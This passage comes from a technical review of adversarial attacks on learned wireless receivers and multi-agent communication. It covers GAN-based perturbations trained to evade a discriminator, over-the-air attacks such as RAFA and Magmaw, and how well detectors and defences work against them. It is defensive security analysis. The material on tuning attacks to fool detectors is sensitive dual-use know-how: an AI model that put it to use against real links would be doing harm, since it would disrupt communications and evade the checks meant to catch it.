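| Modulation | Power peaks, 50 clean and 50 attacked inputs | Power peaks, 200 of each | Class probabilities, 50 of each | Power peaks, 50 clean and 50 other clean inputs |
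|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK (2 symbols) | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻²² | 0.004 |
| QPSK (4) | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.24 |
| 8-PSK (8) | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.36 |
| 16-QAM (16) | 0.24 | 0.014 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.51 |

Class probabilities separated the sets far better than power peaks did. For 16-QAM, the power test missed the attack with 50 inputs and was still not significant at the 1% level with 200. In the last column, two sets of clean BPSK signals gave a p-value of 0.004, so a detector with a 1% threshold would have raised a false alarm.

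Each input had 1,024 samples, or roughly 100 symbols, so a test on 50 inputs uses about 5,000 symbols and a test on 200 uses about 20,000. Every input in the suspect set had been attacked in these tests, but an attacker who altered only one input in 50 would change the distribution far less.

A detector at a receiver also has to work on signals that have crossed a channel. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller argued that the peak-to-average ratio should stay the same, because a channel that weakens strong and weak samples equally doesn't change it. They didn't measure this, and the argument is weaker when echoes of a signal overlap, since they can create new peaks and cancel old ones. They didn't claim the same for class probabilities, because a classifier trained on clean signals may also become unsure when the channel distorts them.

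The attack was not designed to evade either test. An attacker who controls 1,024 samples has enough freedom to keep one power ratio at a normal value, much as Hosseini and colleagues' attackers matched 20 logits. An attack that produced a wrong answer with high confidence would also defeat the probability test.

A companion study found that a defence can weaken a detector used with it. In *Mitigation of Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Classifiers Utilizing AutoEncoder Pre-training*, Kokalj-Filipovic, Miller and colleagues (2019) first trained part of the classifier to compress and reproduce signals, which made it harder to fool. They then repeated the class-probability test with 50 inputs. The p-values were close to zero for the ordinary classifier, but for the pre-trained one they were 0.02 for BPSK, 0.16 for QPSK and 0.5 for 8-PSK. The test still worked on the full dataset, but with small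 samples it had relied on classifier confusion that the pre-training partly removed.

### A generator that imitates noise

A receiver can learn a single fixed perturbation, so Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, trained a network to produce a different universal perturbation every time. The generator takes a random input, called a trigger, and outputs a perturbation within a power limit. Training rewards it for raising the decoder's loss over many messages. Training also rotates each perturbation by a random phase, because a real attacker could not stay synchronised with the sender.

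To make the perturbations look like channel noise, Bahramali and colleagues added a second network, a discriminator, which learns to tell them from Gaussian noise. The two networks train together, and the generator pays a penalty when the discriminator recognises its output. In outline, the generator maximises

decoder's loss + α × similarity to Gaussian noise

where α sets the importance of looking like noise. This is the same kind of two-part objective that attackers used against image detectors, with the discriminator in the detector's place.

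The F1 score measures the discriminator's success by combining precision, the share of flagged items that are attacks, with recall, the share of attacks that are flagged. The results below are for attacks on the (7,4) autoencoder at a PSR of −6 dB.

| Weight on looking like noise (α) | Discriminator's F1 score | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nearly 1 | Full strength |
| 50 | 0.61 | Slightly weaker |
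| 500 | 0.53 | Much weaker, but still a significant rise in errors |

The attack had to weaken as it came to resemble noise, for a reason that applies to anyone who attacks without knowing the message. If a perturbation had exactly the distribution of Gaussian noise and no connection with the message, it would simply be Gaussian noise, and it would do the same damage as jamming. The argument also works for perturbations that are only roughly Gaussian. Write B for the block error rate under attack and J for the rate under Gaussian jamming of the same power. Then

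B − J ≤ TV

where TV is the total variation distance between the distribution of the perturbations and that of the Gaussian noise. Whether the decoder misreads a block depends on the message, the channel noise and the perturbation. Replacing jamming with the attack changes only the last of these, so it can't change the probability of a misread by more than TV. An attacker who knows the message escapes this limit, because they can tie the perturbation to the message while keeping its overall distribution Gaussian.

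The limit matters most when misreads are common. At −2 dB, Ho and colleagues' attack spoiled 20% of blocks, while jamming spoiled 0.9%. A generator would need a total variation of at least 0.19 to do as much damage. At −6 dB on the smaller system, their attack caused a hundred times as many misreads as jamming, but matching it takes a total variation of only about 0.001. An attack that causes only rare errors can therefore look almost exactly like noise.

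Even then, a receiver can detect the damage itself over time by counting misread pilots. If an attack spoils 0.1% of blocks, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 4,600 hidden pilot blocks will be misread. If jamming spoils 0.001% of blocks, the chance is less than 5%. The attacker can avoid detection for longer by attacking only occasionally, but that also reduces the damage.

### What the defender gains from pilots, retraining and the generator itself

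Bahramali and colleagues also tested defences that try to cancel the perturbation or train the decoder to withstand it. In the simplest defence, the receiver collects 10,000 pilot signals, subtracts what the sender transmitted, and averages the remainders. The average estimates any constant perturbation, and the receiver subtracts that estimate from later signals. More knowledgeable defenders use a copy of the attacker's generator.

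| Defence | Against one fixed perturbation | Against the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average from 10,000 pilots | Removes the attack | Works at first, then fails when the attacker trains the perturbations to differ |
| Train a generator of the same design on the same data and subtract its output | No generator to copy | Makes the errors worse |
| Subtract the output of the attacker's exact generator | No generator to copy | Removes the attack |
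| Retrain the decoder on attacked signals | Leaves the attack mostly ineffective | Attack still raises the error rate by four orders of magnitude at −6 dB |

The copied generator fails because its output bears little relation to the transmitted perturbation. The receiver therefore subtracts the wrong signal, which in effect adds a second attack.

The defender's success with the exact generator is harder to explain. Each perturbation depends on a random trigger and undergoes a random phase rotation, and Bahramali and colleagues don't say how the defender would learn either. If the defender uses a different trigger, subtraction can succeed only when the generator's outputs are very similar. They found that the outputs were too similar until they added another term to push them apart, so the claim that the attacker has an extremely large supply of distinct perturbations depends on that term.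 They also think a defender is unlikely ever to obtain the exact generator.

The generator's main advantage over a fixed perturbation is that its attacks work better against defences. Without any defence, it did more damage than a fixed perturbation to the autoencoder, slightly more to a network that detects symbols in a multi-carrier signal, and no more to a modulation classifier. When the receiver subtracted its estimate of the perturbation, the generator still cut the modulation classifier's accuracy from 69% to 23%, while a fixed perturbation cut it only to 67%. The generator's attack was slightly weaker in black-box tests than when the attacker had full knowledge.

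### How detectable the "undetectable" attacks are

A receiver can detect an attack without estimating each perturbation, which it would have to do to cancel the attack. Bahramali and colleagues describe their attack as undetectable because the discriminator, a small network with one hidden layer of 50 units, had low scores. During training, they gave the Gaussian noise the same mean and spread as the perturbations, and therefore the same power, so the discriminator could learn only differences in shape. A receiver would instead compare the attacked signal with its normal noise, which lacks the power that the perturbation adds.

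The (7,4) system sends 4 bits in seven channel uses, so at an Eb/N0 of 10 dB the noise has 17.5% of the signal's power. A perturbation at −6 dB has 25% of the signal's power, or 1.4 times as much as the noise. The attack therefore raises total interference to about 2.4 times its normal level. (The noise formula in Sadeghi and Larsson's paper, read literally, halves the noise and gives a perturbation-to-noise ratio of 2.9.)

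A simple energy test would detect the attack. If the receiver knows its noise level, it can subtract a known pilot block and sum the squares of the 14 remaining values. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this test flags 60% to 65% of attacked pilot blocks, and pooling ten blocks raises the detection rate above 99.99%. An uncertainty of 0.5 dB in the noise level is 12%, far too little to hide a rise of 140%. The 10,000 pilots that could not cancel the generator's perturbations would have been more than enough to detect them.

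This test works on blocks whose content the receiver already knows. For other blocks, the receiver has to subtract its best guess at the message, and if that guess is wrong, the subtraction also removes part of the perturbation. The result also depends on link quality. A −6 dB perturbation is weaker than the noise whenever Eb/N0 is below about 8.4 dB. At an Eb/N0 of 0 dB, it has only 14% of the noise power, barely more than the 12% that uncertainty about the noise level can hide, although at that noise level the receiver already misreads many blocks without an attack.

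An energy alarm does not restore the message. A receiver that discards everything during an attack keeps the attacker from passing off wrong messages as right ones, but it also loses the link, and an ordinary jammer could have caused the same loss. Such a receiver still counts as a complete defence if it meets its stated false-alarm rate.

The F1 scores are hard to interpret. Bahramali and colleagues treat 0.5 as random guessing, but that is the score of a detector that flags half of an equal mix of attacks and noise at random. A detector that flags everything scores 0.67 on the same mix, higher than the 0.61 they report. A score of 0.61 could come from a useless detector that flags 78% of inputs at random, or from a useful one that catches 44% of attacks with a 1% false-alarm rate. Only the miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate would distinguish these cases.

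In other ways the discriminator had an easier task than a receiver's detector would. It was trained on labelled examples of the attack, which a detector trained only on normal data never gets, and it examined each perturbation without the signal and channel noise. Its failure is therefore reasonable evidence that a small network cannot identify the attack by its shape. A stronger test would train a new, larger discriminator after the generator was finished, because the generator had been trained to fool the one used in the experiment.

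Later papers have used weaker measures of stealth. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GAN-based Generator of Adversarial Attack*, treat a perturbation as imperceptible if it has no more power than the noise. In simulations of three types of channel, including one for high-speed trains, their generator caused more block errors than earlier attacks of equal power. As evidence of stealth, they plotted clean and attacked waveforms together, and the two almost overlapped.

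However, a perturbation as strong as the noise doubles the total interference. With seven values per block, as in their system, an energy test on ten known blocks would catch about 96% of such attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Their plot shows a signal 8 dB above the noise, so the perturbation's typical amplitude is about 40% of the signal's. Even if a perturbation of that size is hard to see on a plot, the energy test would usually detect it.

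The subtitle of Jiang, Zhang and colleagues' *Intelligent Disruption* (2026) includes the word "undetectable", and they measured stealth by Euclidean distance. They simulated four attackers, each with 16 antennas, targeting four receivers. One network sets the attackers' power to limit interference at receivers they aren't targeting. Another generates perturbations for the current channel and is trained against a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish attacked signals from clean ones. They assumed very well-informed attackers, with access to the receivers' positions and channel estimates. Of the six methods they compared, theirs had the highest success rate and left the received signal closest to its clean version.

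A receiver can't measure that distance, because it never gets the clean signal. It can only check whether the signal it receives is unusual, which distance doesn't reliably indicate. Replacing one valid codeword with another, for example, changes the signal a lot but leaves nothing unusual to detect. Jiang and colleagues trained a discriminator, but their evaluation of stealth includes no detection rates for it or any other detector.

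Jiang and colleagues also tested the two main components of their method separately. The channel-adapted generator without power control made smaller changes but succeeded less often than the full method. Power control without that generator succeeded more often than the generator alone but made larger changes. These results fit the trade-off in Bahramali and colleagues' work, but they don't show where a real detector would start to raise alarms. The trade-off also depends on the attack's design. Removing the part of the generator that processes channel information lowered the success rate and made the changes larger, so a better design can raise the success rate while making the changes smaller.

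Together, these papers give good evidence that attackers can disrupt a learned link in simulation without knowing the message, but much weaker evidence that they can do so undetected. None of the three tested its attack against a receiver that measured noise power, checked hidden pilots and used a separately trained detector, although the first two measures add little overhead.

### Receivers that adapt to the attack

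Recent defences use attack detection to choose how to process a signal, instead of only raising an alarm. In *ROME*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that a network hardened against strong attacks tends to do worse on clean signals, so their receiver keeps several image classifiers hardened to different degrees. A detector estimates whether an attack is present and how powerful it is, and the receiver gives more weight to the hardened classifiers when the attack looks strong. They also point out that some earlier defences trained a detector alongside the receiver but didn't use it once the link was running.

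Zhou and colleagues also built a stronger attack to test against. Bahramali and colleagues' generator works best at the power it was trained for, so Zhou and colleagues give theirs the power limit in advance. The attacker can then lower the power to make the attack harder to detect or raise it to do more damage.

*TwinViT-DeepJSCC* (Fallahreyhani, Azmi and colleagues, 2026) protects a DeepJSCC image link. Two encoders each produce half of the radio symbols from the image, so the defence uses no extra bandwidth. Before transmission, each encoder drops the parts of its output that it has learned are most sensitive to attack. The receiver then works in four steps.

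1. It combines the two halves, giving more weight to the one that seems more reliable.
2. It measures how much the halves disagree and compares this with the disagreement on clean signals at the same noise level.
3. It estimates how badly the signal is corrupted from the disagreement, the noise level and its uncertainty about which half to trust.
4. It cleans the signal with a diffusion model, a network that removes noise in stages. The worse the estimated corruption, the more stages it uses.

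The disagreement score resembles a normal-only detector because clean signals alone determine what counts as normal, but the network that estimates the corruption trains on pairs of clean and corrupted signals.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Fallahreyhani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Classify a transmitted image | Reconstruct and classify small colour images in 100 classes |
| Where the attack enters | On the radio channel | In the image before encoding, or on the radio channel |
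| Receiver's response | Shifts weight between classifiers according to the estimated attack power | Cleans the signal more deeply when corruption seems worse |
| Reported gain in simulation | Adapts to varying attack power while keeping performance on clean signals | Up to 10.8 dB better image quality under channel attacks; up to 38 percentage points higher accuracy under image attacks |
| What the attacker knows or aims at | Knows the target network and the channel statistics; aims to raise the classifier's loss | Aims to raise the reconstruction error, the classification error or both |

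The image-quality figure means that the squared error fell by a factor of about 12. This is the largest gain in the comparison, measured against a DeepJSCC system with no explicit defence, so it excludes any resistance plain DeepJSCC already has. Against image attacks, the largest accuracy gain over the best competing defence was about 13 percentage points.

Fallahreyhani and colleagues list other designs that use diffusion models at the receiver. SecDiff repairs signals after an attacker has forged pilots or jammed some of the frequencies, and DiffuSeC adapts its cleaning to the attack while the link is running. This cleaning moves a signal towards the kind of signal the model learned from clean data. That should help when an attack leaves the signal looking odd, but if the attacked signal already looks like a normal signal for the wrong picture, the model will probably change it little.

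Both adaptive receivers also give attackers a new target. In Zhou and colleagues' system, an attacker who made the detector underestimate the perturbation's power would cause the receiver to rely on the less hardened classifiers. In the twin-encoder system, the corruption estimate depends on just three numbers, so a perturbation that kept all three normal would trigger only light cleaning. Fallahreyhani and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, which is that comparing the reliability of the two halves can't identify corruption that affects both alike. An attack on the image before encoding reaches both halves.

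An adaptive attack on either system would have to include these estimates in its objective. Zhou and colleagues state an attacker objective that includes the classifier's loss but has no term for the detector. Fallahreyhani and colleagues design their attacks to cause errors in the final output, which in principle includes the effect of the whole defence. But their receiver rounds the number of cleaning stages to a whole number and adds random noise before cleaning, and their sender either keeps or drops each part entirely. Gradients pass poorly through such steps, so part of the reported gain may come from attack searches that stalled.

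## Attacks tested on real radio hardware

Delays, clock differences and reflections change a perturbation on its way from the attacker's antenna to the receiver. Researchers have built attacks that allow for these changes and tested them on real radios a few metres apart. In the two most thorough experiments, RAFA and Magmaw, the attacks did clear damage, but neither experiment included a detector trained only on normal signals.

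### How the air changes a perturbation

Wi-Fi and modern mobile networks use orthogonal frequency-division multiplexing (OFDM), which splits a channel into many narrow subcarriers and sends a separate symbol on each. If the attacker's signal arrives late, the delay rotates the phase of each subcarrier by a different amount. On a 20 MHz Wi-Fi channel with 64 subcarriers, a delay of 50 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel 15 metres, spreads these rotations over almost a full turn.

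Clock differences add another rotation. If two 2.4 GHz transmitters differ in frequency by one part per million, the phase between them makes a full turn every 0.4 milliseconds, so the attacker can't choose the phase at which the perturbation meets the signal. For a decoder that behaves linearly, a phase error of φ multiplies the perturbation's intended effect by cos φ. The effect keeps at least half its strength at only a third of all possible phases, and at half of them the perturbation helps the receiver.

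Reflections also change the strength and phase of each subcarrier. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020), simulated attacks failed when the attacker ignored how the path to the receiver changes the signal. An attacker can estimate that path by listening to the receiver's transmissions, because a radio path is the same in both directions. But the estimate soon goes out of date if anything moves. At 5 GHz, moving an antenna by 3 centimetres can change the path completely.

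The attacker also does not know the sender's data or settings. The sender may change its modulation, coding rate or the order in which it fills the subcarriers, and a perturbation made for one arrangement may have little effect on another.

Noise can also remove the effect of a perturbation that isn't tailored to the signal. Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks*, attacked a modulation classifier and added simulated noise after the perturbation. With enough noise, universal perturbations had no effect, while tailored ones still worked when the noise was as strong as the perturbation. They then broadcast attacked signals between two radios 4 to 16 feet apart. At 4 feet, the classifier did slightly worse than in simulation on both clean and attacked signals, so the real channel had not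 removed the attack. But a cable synchronised the two radios' clocks, so the attack did not have to withstand the frequency error between them.

Distance also limits the attacker, because received power in free space falls with the square of distance. An attacker ten times as far from the receiver as the sender is would need ten times the sender's power to reach a PSR of −10 dB, or equal power to reach −20 dB.

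Some tests on real devices leave out all of these effects. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked a system that recognises transmitters by tiny flaws in their hardware. Using signals recorded from ten commercial devices, they made the classifier misidentify 81.7% of packets, even though the attacker knew almost nothing about it. But they added the perturbation to the classifier's input on a computer and never transmitted it. Recent simulations can favour the attacker just as much. The attacker in *Energy-Efficient Risk-Constrained Adaptive Semantic Communications Under Uncertain Adversarial Threats* (2026) knows the current channel and every parameter of the link.

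### RAFA: attacking a base station's channel measurements

In *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) built an attack called RAFA (Radio Frequency Attack) that needs no coordination with the sender or receiver. They aimed it at two neural networks that use a base station's measurements of the radio channel. FIRE uses the channel from a phone to the base station to predict the channel in the other direction, which the base station needs in order to use its antennas efficiently. DLoc estimates a device's location.

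In both cases, the device sends a preamble, a publicly known pattern that lets the base station measure the channel. Neither case involves a learned communication system, because no neural network encodes the signal. The attack is also easier than on a learned link, because the attacker knows the preamble in advance.

The FIRE test took place in a 10-by-7-metre laboratory. A Wi-Fi router with four antennas served as the base station. The client and the attacker each used a single-antenna software-defined radio, which can transmit any waveform a computer gives it. The client moved between 16 positions while the router and the attacker stayed still. The attacker knew FIRE's parameters and had data similar to FIRE's training data, but did not know where the client was or when it would transmit.

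Liu and colleagues measured the loss in prediction quality instead of a success rate. FIRE's predictions normally had an SNR of 17.8 dB, and RAFA lowered it by about 4.1 dB, roughly twice as much as Gaussian noise under the same amplitude limit. They calculated that this would cut the data rate by 27%, compared with 13% for noise and 14% for a universal perturbation that ignored the path and the clock differences. Optimising the perturbation therefore gained the attacker almost nothing over noise unless it allowed for these physical effects. RAFA's average power was 4.7% of the client's, a PSR of about −13 dB.

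The most important physical effect depended on the target. Against FIRE, ignoring the attacker's path reduced the damage by 60%, while ignoring timing and phase errors reduced it by only 7.5%, because FIRE corrects some of these errors itself. Against DLoc, which combines signals from four routers, ignoring timing and phase errors reduced the damage by 73%.

The DLoc results came from a simulation based on recorded measurements. RAFA raised the median position error from 1.04 to 1.75 metres, using a perturbation with about half the power of the real signal. The attacker needed a strong perturbation because a single antenna has little control over what 16 separate antennas receive.

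In another simulation, an attacker who knew the exact input to FIRE lowered the SNR by 11.0 dB, compared with 7.8 dB for RAFA at the same amplitude limit. Knowing the network's parameters mattered much less. A perturbation designed on a substitute network did only 0.5 dB less damage than one designed on FIRE itself, although the substitute was trained on data from the same laboratory.

RAFA also has to recompute its perturbation when the attacker's path changes, which took 13 to 30 seconds on an inexpensive graphics card. That is fast enough when the attacker and base station stay still in a quiet room, but far too slow if either moves. Better hardware would shorten the delay.

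The only defence they tried was adversarial training, which restored about half of the lost SNR under a stronger version of the attack. They described RAFA as surreptitious because of its low power, but did not test it against a detector.

A steady perturbation could be difficult to detect from the preamble alone, because the receiver uses the preamble to estimate the channel and the perturbation looks like a slightly different channel. A detector would need information about which channels are plausible, or would need to compare the preamble with known symbols sent later.

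### Magmaw: one attack on four kinds of link

In *Magmaw*, Chang, Sun and colleagues (2025) attacked complete learned links. They built DeepJSCC systems for images, video, speech and text, and sent the encoders' output over OFDM. Unlike the original DeepJSCC system, theirs round each symbol to one of the 4, 16 or 64 values that ordinary Wi-Fi uses.

The sender and receiver were software-defined radios connected to laptops, and a third radio with one antenna transmitted the attack. The room was about 10 by 8 metres. The attack worked in both layouts tested, one with a clear line of sight between the sender and receiver and one without.

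The attacker knew the general type of network, the carrier frequency and the possible coding rates. They did not know the target's parameters, the kind of data, the modulation, the sender's path or the exact timing, and could not query the target. They trained a generator on substitute networks, varying the data type, protocol settings, channel and timing so that its perturbations would work in all of these conditions. The generator also had to produce varied perturbations that were hard to recognise, as did the one that Bahramali and colleagues tested in simulation.

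Two of these choices favoured the attacker. First, the substitutes closely resembled the targets. The image encoder had eight layers, for example, and its substitutes had six or ten. Second, the attacker trained on 2,000 measurements of the path from their own transmitter to the receiver, which Chang and colleagues collected by moving the antenna. A real attacker might not be able to make so many measurements near the target.

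They tested PSRs from −20 to −10 dB.

| Link | Effect of the attack |
|---|---|
| Image | Quality fell by up to 8.04 dB, meaning over six times the squared error |
| Video | Quality fell by up to 8.29 dB, as errors in one frame carried over to the next |
| Speech | Up to 3.91 times the squared error caused by other attacks |
| Text | BLEU score, which measures overlap with the original on a scale from 0 to 1, fell as low as 0.338 |

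In one example, the sender transmitted "Due to their geographical location" and the receiver decoded "Due also their learning minister". The decoded words are all ordinary, so a spelling check would not catch the error.

On the image link, Magmaw lowered quality by up to 5.68 dB more than a simple universal perturbation, and up to 4.85 dB more than one that allowed only for timing and phase. Bahramali and colleagues' attack did about as much damage as random noise. The comparison is a little unfair, because they designed their attack for short coded messages instead of images, but it shows that success against a small radio autoencoder in simulation is weak evidence that an attack will work against a DeepJSCC link on the air.

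Magmaw also targeted networks that use the received data. Three of these classified human activities in video, and a fourth recognised events from both pictures and sound. The attack changed their answers 81.6% of the time on average, and up to 91.2%. The average was only 8.7% below that of an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier. Forcing a specific wrong answer was harder, but the attack succeeded up to 82% of the time at −10 dB on the event recogniser.

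### How well Magmaw evaded detection

Chang and colleagues trained a detector on clean signals and on attacked signals from their own generator, which had the same design as the attacker's but different parameters. They then fine-tuned it on signals received while the link was performing badly. The detector therefore had more to learn from than one trained only on normal signals. It also had a different design from the network that the attacker had trained against, which makes this a better test than Bahramali and colleagues' simulation.

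The fine-tuned detector caught about 75% of attacks when the attacker trained without the stealth term, which rewards perturbations that are hard to recognise. When the attacker trained with the stealth term, the detector caught at most 12% of attacks on the text link. The next table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector scores a random attacked signal higher than a random clean one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

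| Link | AUC before fine-tuning | AUC after fine-tuning | Signals needed for reliable detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 53.2% | 55.6% | about 550 |
| Video | 52.5% | 54.4% | about 890 |
| Speech | 52.8% | 56.5% | about 400 |
| Text | 53.4% | 57.1% | about 340 |

The last column is an estimate of how many signals the receiver would have to pool to catch 99% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. It assumes the attacker alters every signal, the scores follow bell curves of equal width, and the detector's errors are independent. Errors on a real link would probably be correlated, so the true numbers could be much higher. Even so, a detector that is nearly useless on one signal may expose an attack that lasts several minutes.

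The receiver could also measure how far each symbol is from the nearest permitted value before rounding it. The stealth term does not account for this evidence because it compares clean and attacked symbols only after rounding, which removes most traces of a faint perturbation. On a link with an SNR of 20 dB, a perturbation at −20 dB doubles the total interference, and one at −10 dB multiplies it by 11. A power measurement would reveal either. On a noisier link, with an SNR of 10 dB, the −20 dB attack adds only 10%, which an uncertainty of 0.5 dB in the noise level could hide.

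RAFA and Magmaw can both cope with unknown timing by transmitting continuously, but this gives the receiver another chance to detect them. Between packets, no legitimate signal masks the perturbation, so the receiver can measure it against background noise alone. An attacker can avoid this by transmitting only when the sender does, but must then react within microseconds.

### Robust training, subtraction and the "oracle" defence

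Adversarial training did not protect the Magmaw links, and it made them worse at handling clean signals. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the huge variety of possible perturbations and the differences between the defender's generator and the attacker's.

The adversarial training that Liu and colleagues had proposed, which was designed for a different attack, left FIRE and DLoc vulnerable to Magmaw at −12 dB. Magmaw lowered the SNR of FIRE's predictions by 3.8 dB more than RAFA did, and it raised DLoc's 99th-percentile position error from 1.03 to 9.8 metres.

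Subtracting the output of the defender's generator reduced the accuracy of the networks that use the received data by an average of 3.6%. Subtraction had also made results worse in Bahramali and colleagues' simulations.

The "oracle" defence removed the attack completely, but it assumes that the defender knows everything, including the generator's parameters, the attacker's path, the timing and the arrangement of the symbols. When the defender knew everything except the timing and frequency offsets, the defence reduced the attack's effect by at most 21%. A lack of synchronisation therefore makes a perturbation hard for the defender to cancel, as well as hard for the attacker to aim.

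### The encrypted link

Encrypting the images did not stop the attack, which still lowered image quality by up to 5.88 dB, nearly quadrupling the squared error. Ordinary ciphers work on bits, which DeepJSCC does not produce, so the link used an encryption scheme based on a mathematical problem called learning with errors. Changing a signal encrypted this way has much the same effect after decryption as changing the original.

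The attacker could spoil the image without reading it. Encryption keeps a message secret, but a receiver needs authentication to check that nobody has altered it.

### Evidence from systems in use

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues report an attack of this kind on a deployed system, nor do the more recent papers on learned receivers. One likely reason is that very few learned links exist yet. *Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking* (2026) describes a Wi-Fi receiver that keeps adapting its neural network to the channel and ran in real time on inexpensive radios, but only as a proof of concept. In their survey of secure semantic communication, Zhang and colleagues call for testbeds that include hardware timing faults, moving devices and deliberately injected interference.

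The learned receivers closest to deployment keep a conventional error-correcting decoder. Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker (2026), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders*, simulated attacks on two such 5G receivers. A standard gradient attack did little better than Gaussian jamming, because the gradient almost vanished when propagated back through the decoder. When they aimed the attack at the neural network's output instead, block errors rose by a factor of 10 to 10,000 at the same power. The decoder had made the weakness harder to find without removing it. But their attacker has perfect timing and adds the perturbation directly at the receiver's antennas, and they say their results do not establish that such an attack is feasible over the air.

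Conventional jamming is easier to notice than Magmaw. Chang and colleagues explain that continuous jammers leave detectable traces, and that strong interference disrupts so much of the spectrum that its owners respond quickly. A reactive jammer stays silent until it detects a transmission, but then it also uses high power. An "overshadowing" attack replaces part of a mobile signal with the attacker's own, sent at −3.4 to +3 dB relative to the real signal. This takes at least four times as much power as Magmaw at its strongest.

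An attack at −10 dB or below might not trigger alarms designed for these cases. Ordinary devices nearby would probably keep working, and the victim would receive worse pictures or odd sentences. An operator who never sends known test data over the link could easily mistake the attack for poor reception, so the lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none has happened.

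## Learned messages between cooperating agents

Agents usually send each other messages over an ordinary digital link, so an attacker can't disguise changes as channel noise, and authentication blocks messages from outsiders. The main threat is therefore a corrupted sender, which can change any number in its own message.

The receiver can't check a message by recomputing it, because it doesn't have the sender's observation. A corrupted sender can make up an observation and encode it in the normal way. A detector that examines only the resulting message can't flag it without also flagging honest agents that really saw that scene. The receiver needs other evidence, such as its own sensor readings, other agents' reports, or the sender's past messages and actions.

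### How much damage one sender can do

*Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* measured the damage such attacks do among vehicles that share what their laser scanners detect. Each vehicle encodes its scan as a top-down grid of learned features and broadcasts it. The receiver aligns the grids, combines them and draws boxes around the objects it finds. In the attack, one corrupted vehicle could change each feature value by at most 0.1. It improved its perturbation by one gradient step per frame, starting from the perturbation from the previous frame.

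The table gives average precision (AP), which combines the share of predicted boxes that are correct with the share of objects found, on a scale from 0 to 100. A predicted box is correct if the area it shares with the true box is more than 70% of the area the two boxes cover together. Each group includes the receiver and one attacker.

| Vehicles | AP without attack | AP under attack | Under attack, simple averaging | Under attack, medians |
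|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2 | 7.6 | 0.9 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 | 12.9 | 67.7 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 | 41.8 | 86.3 |

Random changes of the same size had no effect, so the damage came from the direction of the attacker's changes. Honest vehicles dilute the attack because the attacker's share of an average falls from a half to a sixth as the group grows from two vehicles to six. The first three AP columns differ only in the attack and in how the receiver combines messages. The last column uses medians inside the standard fusion network, which limits the attacker further but lowers AP by two to three points in the larger groups when there is no attack.

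More attackers remove some of this protection. AP fell to 35.1 with three coordinated attackers among six vehicles, and to 51.6 with three uncoordinated ones. Larger groups still did better when half the vehicles were attackers, with an AP of 7.6 for two vehicles, 28.3 for four and 35.1 for six.

Retraining the vehicles on attacked messages raised AP under attack from 52.3 to 90.0 in groups of four. Against three attackers, AP was 75.3 for vehicles trained against one attacker and 88.3 for vehicles trained against two. These gains may not hold against stronger attacks, because the test used the same kind of attack as the training, with one gradient step per frame. Many image defences looked just as good until someone ran a stronger search for attacks.

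*Finding the Weakest Link* studied an attacker who alters the messages reaching one agent and knows every parameter of the system. The attacker uses gradients to find which messages, agent and time steps matter most. In a traffic game with up to 20 cars and four junctions, the attacker could alter messages at three-quarters of the time steps. Collisions rose from 0.14 per game to as many as 22 when the cars shared their observations directly, but only from 0.16 to at most 0.67 when they used a small learned vocabulary.

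The vocabulary has four messages, each a pair of values that are +1 or −1. The closest messages are a distance of 2 apart, and the attack could move a message by at most 1. An altered message therefore isn't valid, and a receiver could flag it or round it to the nearest valid message. A corrupted sender would choose another of the four, so the result is little evidence of how well such a vocabulary resists lies. The experiments included no detector, and attacks were treated as harder to detect if they made smaller changes, altered fewer messages or occurred less often.

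### Detectors that judge one message at a time

Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, built a filter that tries to repair suspicious messages. An anomaly detector estimates the probability that a message needs repair, and a reconstructor replaces flagged messages with estimates of the originals. Both parts learn from labelled examples of attacked messages, so the detector is not trained on normal messages alone. The reconstructor is also trained to leave honest messages unchanged, so a false alarm does less harm than it would if the receiver discarded the message.

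The attacker is a network that learns by trial and error to lower the team's total reward, and it is penalised for moving a message far from its original value. In a game where predators must cooperate to catch prey, the attack cut the team's score by 40% in one version and 33% in another. The filter brought both scores almost back to normal. Xue and colleagues then froze the filter and let the attacker train against it, and the scores fell again, by about 30% and 20%.

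They responded by treating attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Each side keeps a collection of strategies. In each round, a new attacker trains against the current mix of filters, and a new filter trains against the current mix of attackers. The algorithm adds each to its side's collection and recalculates how often each side should use each strategy. The defender ends up choosing at random from several filters.

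This training helped only a little. Xue and colleagues' mixture raised the team's expected score by 2% to 11% over a single filter in the predator game and in StarCraft II battles. In a traffic game scored by penalties, it reduced the penalty by 4% to 5%. Keeping old filters in the mixture probably helps, because an attacker can't succeed just by exploiting the latest one. But the expected score doesn't measure how much a new attacker could gain by training against the finished mixture.

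### When honest messages change

A filter can also fail because honest agents change how they communicate. Training rewards useful messages but doesn't determine which numbers carry which information. *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* points out that reordering the features in a message preserves its information but changes its distribution, and that even changing the random seed can produce different features.

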